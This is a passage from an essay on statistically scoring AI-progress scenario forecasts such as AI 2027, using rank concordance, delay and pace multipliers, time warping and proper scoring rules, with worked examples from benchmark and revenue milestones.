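| D and E swap places | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The predicted gaps of all ten pairs add up to 108 months. Swapping B and C barely affects the gap-weighted score because they are only one month apart, while swapping D and E affects it more because they are twelve months apart. The causal version counts only three pairs: AB, BC and, indirectly, AC. Swapping B and C reverses one of these, and swapping D and E reverses none.

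There is a good case for weighting pairs by gap, because a forecaster who puts two events two years apart has committed to their order much more than one who puts them a month apart. But widely separated pairs also tend to be easier to order correctly. In AI 2027, the coding test and the decision whether to slow down are about 27 months apart, while the model able to survive outside the company and the superhuman coder are two months apart. Weighting by gap would make the first pair count more than thirteen times as much as the second, although almost anyone would have got the first pair right. Capping the weight, at six months for example, reduces this imbalance.

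Counting only causal pairs comes closest to testing the scenario's explanation, but it leaves few pairs, only 13 of 77 in AI 2027. A scorer can also give more weight to important milestones. *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, by Kumar and Vassilvitskii, developed this idea for search results, where moving a highly relevant document should count more than moving an irrelevant one. Someone then has to decide which milestones are important, preferably before knowing the outcome.

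In medicine, the choice of weights often makes little difference. Therneau and Atkinson tried four ways of weighting by time on the dataset they thought most likely to show a difference, and the concordance index barely changed. The choice can matter much more in a scenario with a dozen milestones, as the jump from 0.33 to 0.98 in the table shows. It is sensible to report the equal-weight score and the causal score side by side, and to fix any other weights in advance.

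### Pairs that anyone would have got right

A forecast needs little skill to beat a random order. Therneau and Atkinson make this point about doctors, noting that some pairs of patients are so obvious that a person with almost no medical knowledge could order those correctly, toss a coin for the rest, and score slightly better than chance. Scenarios contain many more pairs that are obvious. For example, nearly everyone in April 2025 expected clumsy AI assistants to come before superhuman AI researchers.

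Obvious pairs also distort comparisons between scenarios. A scenario that covers twenty years tends to get a higher tau than one that covers two, because more of its milestones are far apart. Similarly, a medical model that uses age looks better when tested on people aged 20 to 90 than on people aged 60 to 65.

Leaving out pairs whose order follows from their definitions helps only a little. It is better to compare the scenario's order with a naive order that any informed person would have written without reading the scenario. Harrell and colleagues similarly wanted doctors to judge a new medical test by taking into account what the patient's history, a physical examination and routine procedures already show.

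Suppose a scenario ranks 77 pairs and gets 66 right, for a tau of 0.71. A naive order gets 62 right, for a tau of 0.61. The two orders agree on 67 pairs, so only the other ten can distinguish them. On those ten, the scenario is right seven times and the naive order three times. Ten coin tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the scenario's authors knew something others didn't, despite its tau of 0.71.

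The naive order has to come from people who didn't know the outcome. For AI 2027, a scorer could sort the milestones by their median dates in forecasts published before April 2025. Where no such forecasts exist, a few simple rules written down in advance may be enough, such as putting easier tasks before harder ones and new technology before the laws that respond to it. Using two or three naive orders shows whether the result depends on which one the scorer picked.

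### Many milestones from one subject

Suppose a scenario has five milestones for the size of data centres and one for a new law, which it puts last. Data centres can only pass the five sizes in one order, so only the law's place in the order is in doubt. If the law does come last, all 15 pairs are concordant, although the forecaster got only one thing right. If the law comes first, ten pairs are still concordant and tau is 0.33, so the forecaster gets a positive score despite being wrong about the law.

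To avoid this, the scorer can calculate tau separately for each pair of subjects, such as data centres and laws, or revenue and capability, and then average the results. The data centres and the law then contribute a single value of 1 or −1, however many data-centre sizes are on the list. Therneau and Atkinson describe nearly the opposite method for cases where comparisons between groups of patients make no sense. They compare pairs only within each group and add up the counts. In a scenario, pairs within one subject are often uninformative because the milestones all follow a single trend.

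The chance calculation needs correcting too. If A, B and C are three revenue thresholds and D and E are two stages of one law, each set can happen in only one order. The five milestones can then happen in 10 orders instead of 120. A random guess among those 10 has a 10% chance of being perfect, compared with less than 1% before, and a 20% chance of having at most one swap.

A shared trend can mislead even when no order is fixed by definition. MathWorld describes a 2026 result by Xie and Zhu about pairs of random walks, which are quantities that change by random steps. Even if two walks are unrelated, the usual test based on tau will almost always indicate a connection once the walks are long enough, because each position depends on the one before. A list of milestones is much shorter, but many milestones also lie on rising trends, so the usual test probably understates how likely a match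 is to arise by chance.

### Too few milestones

With a short list, even a very good order can be luck. The table shows the maximum number of discordant pairs a forecast can have for a random order to have less than a 5% chance of doing at least as well.

| Milestones | Pairs | Discordant pairs allowed | Tau | Chance of doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | not even a perfect order is enough | 1.00 | 16.7% |
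| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 4.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 4 | 0.62 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 12 | 0.47 | 3.6% |

These figures assume that every order is possible and that the scorer can judge every pair. If some pairs are unranked or some milestones haven't happened yet, a computer can shuffle the actual outcomes several thousand times and count how often the resulting score is at least as good as the real one.

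More milestones help only if they come from different subjects. If the list can't grow, the scorer should at least recalculate tau with each milestone removed in turn, to see how much the result depends on a single entry. For example, the order E, A, B, C, D has a tau of 0.2, which rises to 1 if E is removed and falls to 0 if any other milestone is removed instead. Five milestones are too few to tell whether the forecast was excellent with one bad miss or no better than chance, so the range from 0 to 1 is more informative than the 0.2.

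### Scoring early

An early score mostly compares milestones that have happened with ones that haven't, and the order of those pairs is usually easy to predict. AI 2027 has five milestones whose windows open in 2025, and nine later ones. Suppose exactly those five had happened. The scorer could then judge 48 of the 77 pairs. In 42 of them, one milestone would be past and the other still to come, and the predicted order would be right in all 42. Even if the other six pairs, which compare past milestones with one another, were all reversed, tau would be (42 − 6) / 48 = 0.75.

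Alabdallah and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in medical data. When most patients in a dataset were still alive at the end, the concordance index showed few significant differences between prediction methods. To fix this, they split the index into one part for pairs in which both events have happened and another for pairs in which only one has. In the AI 2027 illustration, the first part would be 0% right and the second 100% right, so readers could see a failure that they would miss in the combined score of 0.75.

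Even with the split, a tau from 2026 is weak evidence about whether the later order is right, because the scenario's more unusual claims are about 2027. Repeating the score on dates fixed in advance, such as every January, with the same list and weights, at least prevents the scorer from stopping when the result looks good.

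## Measuring how late the milestones were

Kendall's tau is the same whether every milestone arrives on its predicted date or ten years after it, so lateness has to be measured separately. The simplest measure is each milestone's delay, which is its actual date minus its predicted date. A scorer can fit a line to several delays to see whether they grow over time. The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027 with a pace multiplier, which divides the speed of actual progress by the speed the scenario predicted.

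### Delay, shift and stretch

Early and late arrivals cancel out in an average delay. If one milestone comes six months early and another six months late, the average delay is zero, even though the forecast missed both dates. It is better to report the average size of the miss as well. If the list is short, it is also better to include the median delay, because one very late milestone can greatly raise the average.

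The average delay also doesn't show what to expect next. Suppose a scenario puts four milestones 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after publication. The table shows two ways these milestones could come six months late on average.

| Predicted wait (months) | Actual wait, shift of 6 months | Actual wait, stretch of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 18 | 16.8 |
| 18 | 24 | 25.2 |
| 24 | 30 | 33.6 |
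| Average delay | 6 | 6 |
| Next milestone, predicted at 36 | 42 | 50.4 |

A shift could come from a single setback, such as a data centre that opens late, after which work continues at the predicted speed. A stretch means progress was slower throughout. The dates these two explanations imply for the next milestone are more than eight months apart.

Real delays rarely follow either pattern exactly, so the scorer fits a line to them:

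actual waiting time = *a* + *b* × predicted waiting time

Waiting times are measured from publication, *a* is the shift in months, and *b* is the stretch. Suppose the four milestones arrive after 11, 17, 27 and 33 months. The average predicted wait is 15 months and the average actual wait is 22. For each milestone, the scorer subtracts 15 from the predicted wait and 22 from the actual wait, then multiplies the two differences. These products add up to 228. The squares of the predicted differences add up to 180. The stretch is 228 / 180, or about 1.27, and the shift is 22 − 1.27 × 15, or about 3 months.

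Neither a shift nor a stretch changes the order, as long as *b* is positive. Milestones happen out of order only when some of them fall far enough from the line. In this example, the largest distance from the line is 1.2 months and neighbouring milestones are 7.6 months apart on it, so they stay in the forecast order.

Leaving out milestones that haven't happened yet makes the fit look better than it should. If the scorer calculates delays 18 months after publication, a milestone predicted at 12 months can only be included if it was at most six months late, so the data favor short delays. The scorer should include the missing milestones as censored observations and record a minimum delay for each. The median delay can often still be calculated. If three milestones came 1, 3 and 4 months late and two others are already at least 5 months late, the median is 4 months no matter when those two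 happen.

### The AI Futures Project's method

The pace multiplier is the reciprocal of the stretch. With no shift, a pace of 0.65 means that every wait is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54, times as long as predicted.

The AI Futures Project describes its method in four steps. Forecasters write a detailed, concrete account of how they think the future will go, then wait. Next they check whether events are roughly on track or are "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are on track, they estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. Finally, they speed up or slow down their forecast for the years ahead by the same factor.

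An estimate of speed means little if events aren't following the scenario's path, so the check on direction has to come first. The project makes this check by comparing the scenario's text with the news. Counting concordant pairs, which are pairs of milestones that happened in the predicted order, would let outsiders repeat the check.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. The project explained in its replies to readers that the data stopped at the end of 2025. The qualitative grades are less rigorous because they rest on the forecasters' own reading and have no numbers attached. They do include misses, such as AI 2027's prediction that OpenBrain would lead its rivals by three to nine months. The project now thinks the leading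 American company is at most two months ahead.

The project then used the pace to move the later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start of this period to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029, so the year of very fast progress becomes a year and a half.

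The project doesn't expect the pace to stay constant, however. It expects slower growth in computing power for training and in the number of human researchers, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching the original timeline is a useful way to summarize past delays but a crude way to forecast new ones. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a member of the team said that a scenario with later dates would not be "just the original plot then stretched out".

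### Two late predictions

AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The gain was 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which is a pace of 0.19 if the scorer compares the actual and predicted scores on the due date.

The scorer can also compare the predicted and actual waiting times. In a 2026 comment on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), the owner of the tracker with 53 predictions estimated that scores passed 85% roughly 10 to 12 months after the target. If mid-2025 means 1 July, the wait was 13 to 15 months instead of the predicted three, or 0.20 to 0.23 of the predicted pace. The two methods agree well here, but the actual date is uncertain because it relies on companies' own results and leaderboards, which use different set-ups. OpenAI has also since warned that models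 were trained on some of the test's problems.

The $500 billion valuation presents a different difficulty, because the pace depends heavily on which days the scorer uses. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October, four months late. June ran from day 59 to day 88 after publication, and October ran from day 181 to day 211, so the pace could be anything from 0.28 to 0.49.

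Comparing levels would work badly for this item because a private company's valuation changes in jumps, when investors buy shares. A scorer could find no progress one month and the full $200 billion the next. A short predicted wait also means that even a modest delay lowers the pace sharply. The same four-month delay would have given a pace of 0.83 for a milestone predicted 20 months ahead. Reporting the delay next to the pace prevents readers from mistaking a short delay on an early milestone for a general slowdown.

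Like AI 2027, respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. They predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expresses doubt that forecasters as a group should change their views much because of such overshooting. But people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so overshooting can still be a larger problem for those with short timelines. Someone could also expect human-level AI later for a reason that these scores don't test, such as a belief that benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability.

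### How the average changes the grade

The 65% comes from averaging within subjects first. The project's category averages and medians range from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The difference comes largely from the seven predictions about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI systems will be able to do with it. This is sensible, since measuring ability directly is more informative than measuring an input to it. The choice changes the superhuman coder's projected date by a year. At a pace of 0.84, the date would move from March 2027 to July 2027, and at 0.58 to July 2028.

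Averaging paces can also mislead. Suppose two milestones are both due after 12 months, but one runs at a pace of 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The average pace is 1, which suggests the scenario is on schedule. But the milestones arrive after 8 and 24 months, so the average wait is 16 months and the combined pace is 0.75. A scorer who wants to project dates should average waiting times.

The project's later estimate of 70–90% comes from grading the scenario again in summer 2026, and Kokotajlo uses 75% as a single figure. The rise from 65% doesn't mean that progress sped up by that much, because the AI Futures Project also changed which predictions it graded. It removed the old ones for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, including the slow SWE-bench result. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a grade for the forecast should keep them,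 including the ones that failed.

Some items also have little to do with the speed of AI progress. The project's largest miss in the summer was a survey measure of how important the public thinks AI is. In the discussion of that update, a team member accepted that public awareness matters when grading AI 2027 as a whole but not when grading its timelines, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it. Leaving the item out would have raised the measured pace and made the projected dates earlier.

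The project's calculation puts the automated coder in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo gave this evidence little weight. He moved his forecast one month earlier because of it and otherwise followed the group's separate model.

### When the predicted curve is in doubt

A pace calculated against a prediction is only as reliable as that prediction. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with one AI 2027 curve and 0.66 times when compared with another. The higher figure uses a central trajectory from the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The lower figure uses the curve from the project's original graph, which contained an error.

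The appropriate figure for grading what readers were shown is 0.66, while 1.04 is relevant to whether the underlying model was sound. The project reported both and added that its newer model would have given a result between them. When a forecaster finds an error only after seeing the outcome, keeping both figures guards against correcting only the mistakes that lowered the grade.

The gap between the two curves grows with time. The April 2025 model puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the newer model puts it at about a year, which is roughly 17 times as long, or about four doublings. At one doubling every four months, a result in December 2026 that is on time by the April 2025 curve could be 16 months late by the newer one.

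The project's estimate of research uplift for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, which implies almost no progress in nine months. But the project has since lowered its estimate for early 2025, so by its current estimates uplift did rise during the year. In its replies to readers, the project says that the grade for research uplift is arguably too harsh for this reason.

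A shift describes this error better than a pace does. If uplift has grown at the predicted rate but started nine months behind, it would reach 1.9x, the scenario's value for the end of 2026, around September 2027. A pace close to zero would put that many years away. The estimates are so uncertain that the September date is only an illustration, but the gap between the two projections shows why a scorer should fit *a* as well as *b*.

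### Separating timing from size

A single pace also assumes that progress was slower than forecast by the same factor throughout. Dynamic time warping allows the factor to change. Engineers used the method for speech recognition, because people say the same word at different speeds and slow down at different points in it. It matches every point on one curve with one or more points on the other, keeping the points in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total difference.

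Suppose a scenario predicts quarterly test scores of 40, 60, 80, 90 and 90, and the actual scores are 40, 40, 60, 80 and 90. Comparing the scores quarter by quarter gives differences of 0, 20, 20, 10 and 0, which total 50. Warping matches the predicted 40 to both actual 40s, the predicted 60 and 80 to the actual 60 and 80, and both predicted 90s to the actual 90. The total difference falls to zero, and the matching shows that scores of 60, 80 and 90 were each reached one quarter later than predicted.

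A computer finds the best matching by filling in a table. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the smallest total difference after matching the first *i* predicted points with the first *j* actual ones. Then

*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*xᵢ* − *yⱼ*| + the smallest of *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) and *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)

where *xᵢ* and *yⱼ* are the two scores being matched. The three options correspond to moving forwards on the predicted curve, on the actual curve or on both.

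Without a limit on how far it can move dates, warping would not penalize any delay, however long, so the scorer has to report how far the matching moved them. Warping only moves forwards, so it can't align two milestones that happened in reverse order. It measures timing within a fixed order and can't replace tau. It also needs many readings, so it suits a series such as revenue or time horizons better than milestones with one date each.

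Weather and flood forecasters separate errors of timing from errors of size because a single score can count one timing error twice. Suppose a forecast has a river at 1, 5, 1 and 1 metres on four successive days, and the actual levels are 1, 1, 5 and 1. The flood was the predicted height but came a day late. The squared errors add up to 32, because the forecast is wrong on the second day, when the predicted flood didn't come, and again on the third, when it did. A useless forecast of 2 metres every day would score much better, at 12. Shifting the original forecast a day later before measuring size gives a much fairer description of it, with a timing error of one day and a size error of zero.

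The SWE-bench prediction could be double counted in the same way. The actual score was 10.5 points below the prediction in mid-2025, and it passed the threshold 10 to 12 months late. Both figures describe the same miss, so a scorer who enters them as two items would count it against AI 2027 twice.

### The agents of mid-2025

AI 2027's predictions about AI agents for mid-2025 mostly came true in the right order but late. It predicted that companies would advertise assistants that could order food or add up a budget, but that few people would use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and had trouble attracting users, as predicted. The early-2026 chapter, about AI taking over routine coding, came next, and the AI Futures Project considers it "very on-point".

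The predicted test scores took longer to reach. Besides the SWE-bench figure, AI 2027 predicted 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled person scores about 70%. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared these predictions with results in early October 2025. On 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified. Four days later, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld. The post concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario, "weeks, not months".

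Readers disputed the results. The 82% came from a set-up that makes several attempts in parallel, and it was still below the target. Aaron Staley pointed out that the new OSWorld scores came from a revised test. The revised test isn't clearly easier, since one older model's score rose from 28% to 36% and another's fell from 38% to 31%, but the change makes the date less certain.

They also disputed what a month's delay meant. One commenter noted that August was only about four months after publication, so arriving in late September meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. The scores were also still a few points below the prediction, and the commenter thought that reaching it in October or November would make the wait 40–50% too long. The post's author accepted 25% as a working figure. With that delay, events that the scenario dates to January 2027 would take 26 months instead of 21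 and happen in June 2027.

Even that figure depends on reading "mid-2025" as August. The table assumes, generously, that agents reached the predicted scores on 29 September 2025 and that the pace stays the same after that.

| "Mid-2025" means | Pace | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 0.50 | February 2029 |
| 1 August | 0.67 | February 2028 |
| 31 August | 0.84 | July 2027 |

Choosing a different day within the same vague window shifts the projected date of the superhuman coder by a year and a half. Estimates from the first few months are too unstable to extrapolate from, which is another reason to set the windows before looking at the results.

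The phrase "33% slower" also caused confusion. A reader calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month instead of the three that AI 2027 implied. To work out what 33% slower would mean, the post's author lengthened the 21 months by a third, to 28. But at two-thirds of the speed, the same progress takes 50% longer, or 31.5 months. The events of January 2027 would then happen in November 2027 instead of August. Giving the pace as a multiplier avoids this mistake.

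### When unequal speeds reverse the order

The order of milestones can change when different kinds of progress run at different paces. Let two milestones be predicted *t*₁ and *t*₂ months after publication, with *t*₁ the smaller, and let them progress at paces *p*₁ and *p*₂. They arrive after *t*₁/*p*₁ and *t*₂/*p*₂ months. The milestone predicted to come later arrives first if *t*₂/*p*₂ is smaller than *t*₁/*p*₁, which is the same as

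*p*₂/*p*₁ > *t*₂/*t*₁

Suppose a capability is predicted to arrive after 12 months and a new law after 18. If the capability progresses at 0.6 times the predicted pace, it arrives after 20 months. If the law keeps to its predicted pace, it arrives after 18 months, before the capability. To arrive first, the law had to move more than 1.5 times as fast as the capability, relative to prediction, and it moved 1.67 times as fast. The capability was eight months late and the law was on time, which more than closed the predicted six-month gap.

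The condition depends on the ratio of the waiting times, so the same gap in months is easier to reverse the further it lies in the future. The table applies this condition to four pairs from AI 2027, using the middle of each broad window and the start of the month for single-month dates. The window for hacking is late 2025, as in the story.

| Predicted first | Predicted second | Waits in months | Second must be faster by a factor of |
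|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test | Junior software jobs hit | 3 and 19 | 6.3 |
| Good at hacking | Able to survive outside | 7 and 21 | 3.0 |
| Direct defence contract | Safety sympathisers sidelined | 19 and 26 | 1.4 |
| Able to survive outside | Superhuman coder | 21 and 23 | 1.1 |

In every pair except the last, the scenario presents the first milestone as a cause of the second. If the second milestone really needs the first, it can't happen earlier, however fast everything else moves. If the law in the earlier example needed the capability, it could not have passed before month 20, and its pace could have been at most 0.9. Part of the law's delay would then be the capability's delay counted twice.

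When milestones depend on each other, the scorer should also measure each step from the one before. AI 2027 predicts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and the superhuman researcher six months later, in September. If both came a year late, the researcher would arrive 41 months after publication instead of 29, which is 0.71 of the predicted pace. But the step from coder to researcher would still take six months, so the scenario would be right about how fast AI improves once it can do the coding.

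Unequal speeds have already reversed the order of one pair of milestones that the scenario doesn't connect causally. AI 2027 put the coding test about three months after publication and the leading company's $18 billion in annualised revenue about nine months after it, so revenue had to move more than three times as fast, relative to its schedule, to come first. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while progress on the coding test was about 0.2 times the predicted pace. Revenue was therefore moving about five times as fast, and it passed its threshold months before the coding score did.

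## Scoring order and timing when the forecast gives probabilities

AI 2027 put the coding test before the revenue milestone, but they happened in the opposite order. How bad a mistake that was depends on how confident the forecasters were. Giving the predicted order a 95% chance would have been a much worse error than giving it 55%, which is close to even odds. The story doesn't give a probability for the order, so tau and the delay measure how far it missed but not whether the forecasters were overconfident.

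A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and events, so checking it takes many stated probabilities and many outcomes. The AI Futures Project presents AI 2027 as one of many possible futures. Treating every step in it as a certain prediction would be unfair, because even a perfect forecaster's story would usually get some step wrong.

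Alexander's remark that the story is faster than about four in five possible futures implies that each milestone has about a one in five chance of arriving by its date. But the milestones all belong to the same history, so if AI progress is slow, nearly all of them will be late together. Forty late milestones may therefore provide little more evidence than four.

The scorer therefore has to ask the forecasters for probabilities as well as a story. For each pair of milestones, they can state the probability that A comes before B. If it's possible that neither might happen, the question needs a third answer, such as "neither by 2035". Or they can give a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of dates. In practice this is usually a few thousand simulated futures, and the pairwise probability is the share in which A comes before B.

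### The Brier score for pairs

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, from 1950, is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

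Suppose a forecaster believes that A has a 70% chance of coming first. If they report 70%, their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. If the errors were not squared, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster would score better by exaggerating.

In the next example, three milestones happen in the order A, C, B. The last column is for a story that told them in the order A, B, C, scored as if it gave 100% probability to its order for every pair.

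| Pair | Forecast probability | Correct? | Penalty | Penalty for the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| A before C | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| B before C | 60% | no | 0.36 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The story gets two of the three pairs right but still scores worse than that, only because the scorer treated its order as certain when the authors never claimed it was.

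Pairs that share a milestone are not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of A, B, C and D a 90% chance of coming before E, and then E comes first. If the four forecasts were independent, the chance of all four failing would be one in 10,000. But a single political decision that brings E forward could make them all fail, so the chance could be as high as one in ten. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is still proper, so forecasters still do best on average over pairs by reporting their true probabilities. However, the overlap between pairs makes one forecaster's lead over another look more solid than it is. The scorer can check a lead by removing one milestone at a time, as with tau.

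Dividing the forecaster's penalty by a benchmark's and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that is easier to read. Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, rescale the Brier score this way for medical predictions. Here, 1 − 0.14 / 0.25 is about 0.45, so the forecaster's penalty is about 45% lower than the coin-flipper's. This rescaling is harmless when the benchmark always scores 0.25. When the benchmark is a naive forecast whose penalty depends on what happens, Gneiting and Raftery warn that the rescaled score is generally not proper. They add that forecasters gain less from gaming it as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a scenario contains few independent forecasts.

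Pairwise probabilities also can't distinguish between some forecasts of the whole order. One forecaster might be sure that the order will be either A, B, C or C, B, A, and give each a 50% chance. Another might give all six possible orders the same chance. Both would give 50% for every pair, so they would get identical Brier scores. To tell them apart, the scorer needs the probability each gave to the whole order.

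### Splitting the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If they gave the event 50%, the score is 0.69. A probability of 10% gives 2.30, and 0% gives an infinite score. For dates, the score uses the probability density, which is roughly the probability per month around the actual date.

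Anyone who knows the dates of all the milestones also knows their order. The density of the dates is therefore exactly the probability of the order multiplied by the density of the dates given that order, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *f*(dates) = log *P*(order) + log *f*(dates given the order)

The first term scores the order and the second scores the timing. Each is proper by itself, and the two add up to the full score without counting anything twice.

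Suppose a forecaster expects milestone A after 12 months on average and milestone B after 24, and treats the two as independent with exponential waiting times. This means that a milestone that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening in the next month, however long the wait has been. A's rate is 1/12 per month and B's is 1/24.

The chance that A comes first is its share of the total rate, (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/24), or 2/3. The wait for the first milestone, whichever it is, has a rate of 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, so it lasts eight months on average. If A comes first, B's remaining wait still has a rate of 1/24, as if the clock had just started. The density for A after *a* months and B after *b* months is therefore

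2/3 × (1/8)*e*^(−*a*/8) × (1/24)*e*^(−(*b* − *a*)/24)

Multiplying this out gives (1/12)*e*^(−*a*/12) × (1/24)*e*^(−*b*/24), the product of the two original densities. The table shows the penalties for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Order | Timing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 10 months, B after 30 | 0.41 | 7.34 | 7.75 |
| B after 10 months, A after 30 | 1.10 | 7.48 | 8.58 |
| A after 20 months, B after 60 | 0.41 | 9.42 | 9.83 |

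Reversing the order mainly worsens the forecaster's score in the order column, while doubling both waits worsens only the score in the timing column. The timing figures are much larger than the order figures, but their size depends on the unit of time. Measuring in years instead of months would lower each timing figure by 4.97 and leave the order column unchanged. Only differences between forecasters' scores on the same milestones are meaningful.

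Suppose a second forecaster expects both milestones to take twice as long, 24 and 48 months, but gives A the same 2/3 chance of coming first. If the milestones arrive after 20 and 60 months, the second forecaster's total penalty is 9.13, lower than the first forecaster's 9.83. The difference comes entirely from timing.

### More than two milestones

With a longer list, the same race between exponential clocks produces the Plackett-Luce model of rankings. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the model to Luce's 1959 work on choice and a 1975 paper by Plackett. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first from all the items, then from those left. At each step, an item's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the remaining items. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives a short proof that exponential waiting times lead to exactly these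 probabilities, with the rates as the weights.

If A, B and C have average waits of 12, 24 and 48 months, their rates are in the ratio 4:2:1. The order A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The reverse order has a probability of 1/7 × 2/6, or about 5%.

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) lists two useful properties of the model. First, multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the probability of any order, so neither does stretching all the expected waits by the same factor. Second, leaving items out doesn't change the order probabilities for the items that remain. For example, A comes before C with a probability of 4/5 whether or not B is on the list. A scorer can therefore compare two forecasters on the milestones their lists share.

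The model fits poorly when one milestone can't happen without another. Because it starts every clock on the same day, it always leaves some chance that a law passed in response to a strike comes before the strike. A simulation that starts the law's clock only after the strike avoids this. Exponential clocks also never tie, but two milestones may well be dated to the same month when sources give no exact day. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) allows for ties by counting the waits in whole periods.

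### Milestones that have not happened yet

If a milestone is censored, meaning it hasn't happened by the scoring day, the log score uses the probability the forecaster gave to its happening later. A forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of happening by the scoring day gets a penalty of 0.69, and one who gave it 20% gets a penalty of 0.22. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive this from a general method of censoring the forecast in the same way as the data and then applying the ordinary score. They assume that the cut-off carries no information about when the event will happen, and a scoring day fixed in advance meets that condition.

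The penalty can still be split into order and timing when some milestones have not happened yet. Suppose A happens after 10 months and B has not happened by month 18, when the scorer calculates the result. B can now only come after A, so the order penalty is already final at 0.41. The timing penalty includes 3.33 for the wait until A and 0.33 for the eight months since then without B. If neither milestone has happened by month 18, the penalty is 2.25, all of it for timing.

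The log score looks only at the density on the actual date, so a forecast concentrated on June gets no credit if the event comes in July. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does reward near misses. It takes the Brier penalty for "will it happen by this date?" and adds it up over all possible dates:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the event happens by *x*, and the second term is 1 from the actual date *y* onwards and 0 before it. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to months 12, 24, 36 and 48, and the event happens in month 24. The squared differences are 0.0625 for the year before the event, 0.25 for the year after it and 0.0625 for the year after that. They sum to 0.375, which multiplied by twelve months gives a CRPS of 4.5 months. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the size of the miss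 in months, so a story that put the event in month 12 would score 12.

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an event will never happen and it then does, the CRPS is infinite, because the squared difference never falls below 0.01. The scorer therefore has to stop adding up the squared differences at some fixed date. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version for censored data and claimed it was proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) showed that it isn't. That version stops at the cut-off for events that haven't happened but continues to infinity for those that have, so forecasters can lower their expected penalty by claiming that everything will happen before the cut-off. In one constructed case, a false forecast scored 1.6 and the true distribution 3.9, where lower is better. Jonkers and colleagues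 stop at the cut-off in both cases, which fixes the problem. Rindt and colleagues also proved that the censored log score is proper, so it's the safer choice for a scorer who wants to avoid this issue.

Scoring each date separately doesn't test the predicted order. Suppose two forecasters agree that milestone A is equally likely to happen in month 10 or 20, and milestone B in month 11 or 21. One thinks B always follows A by a month and is therefore certain that A comes first. The other treats the dates as independent, which gives A a 75% chance of coming first. Both forecasters get the same score on each date.

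### Why the concordance index can't grade probabilities

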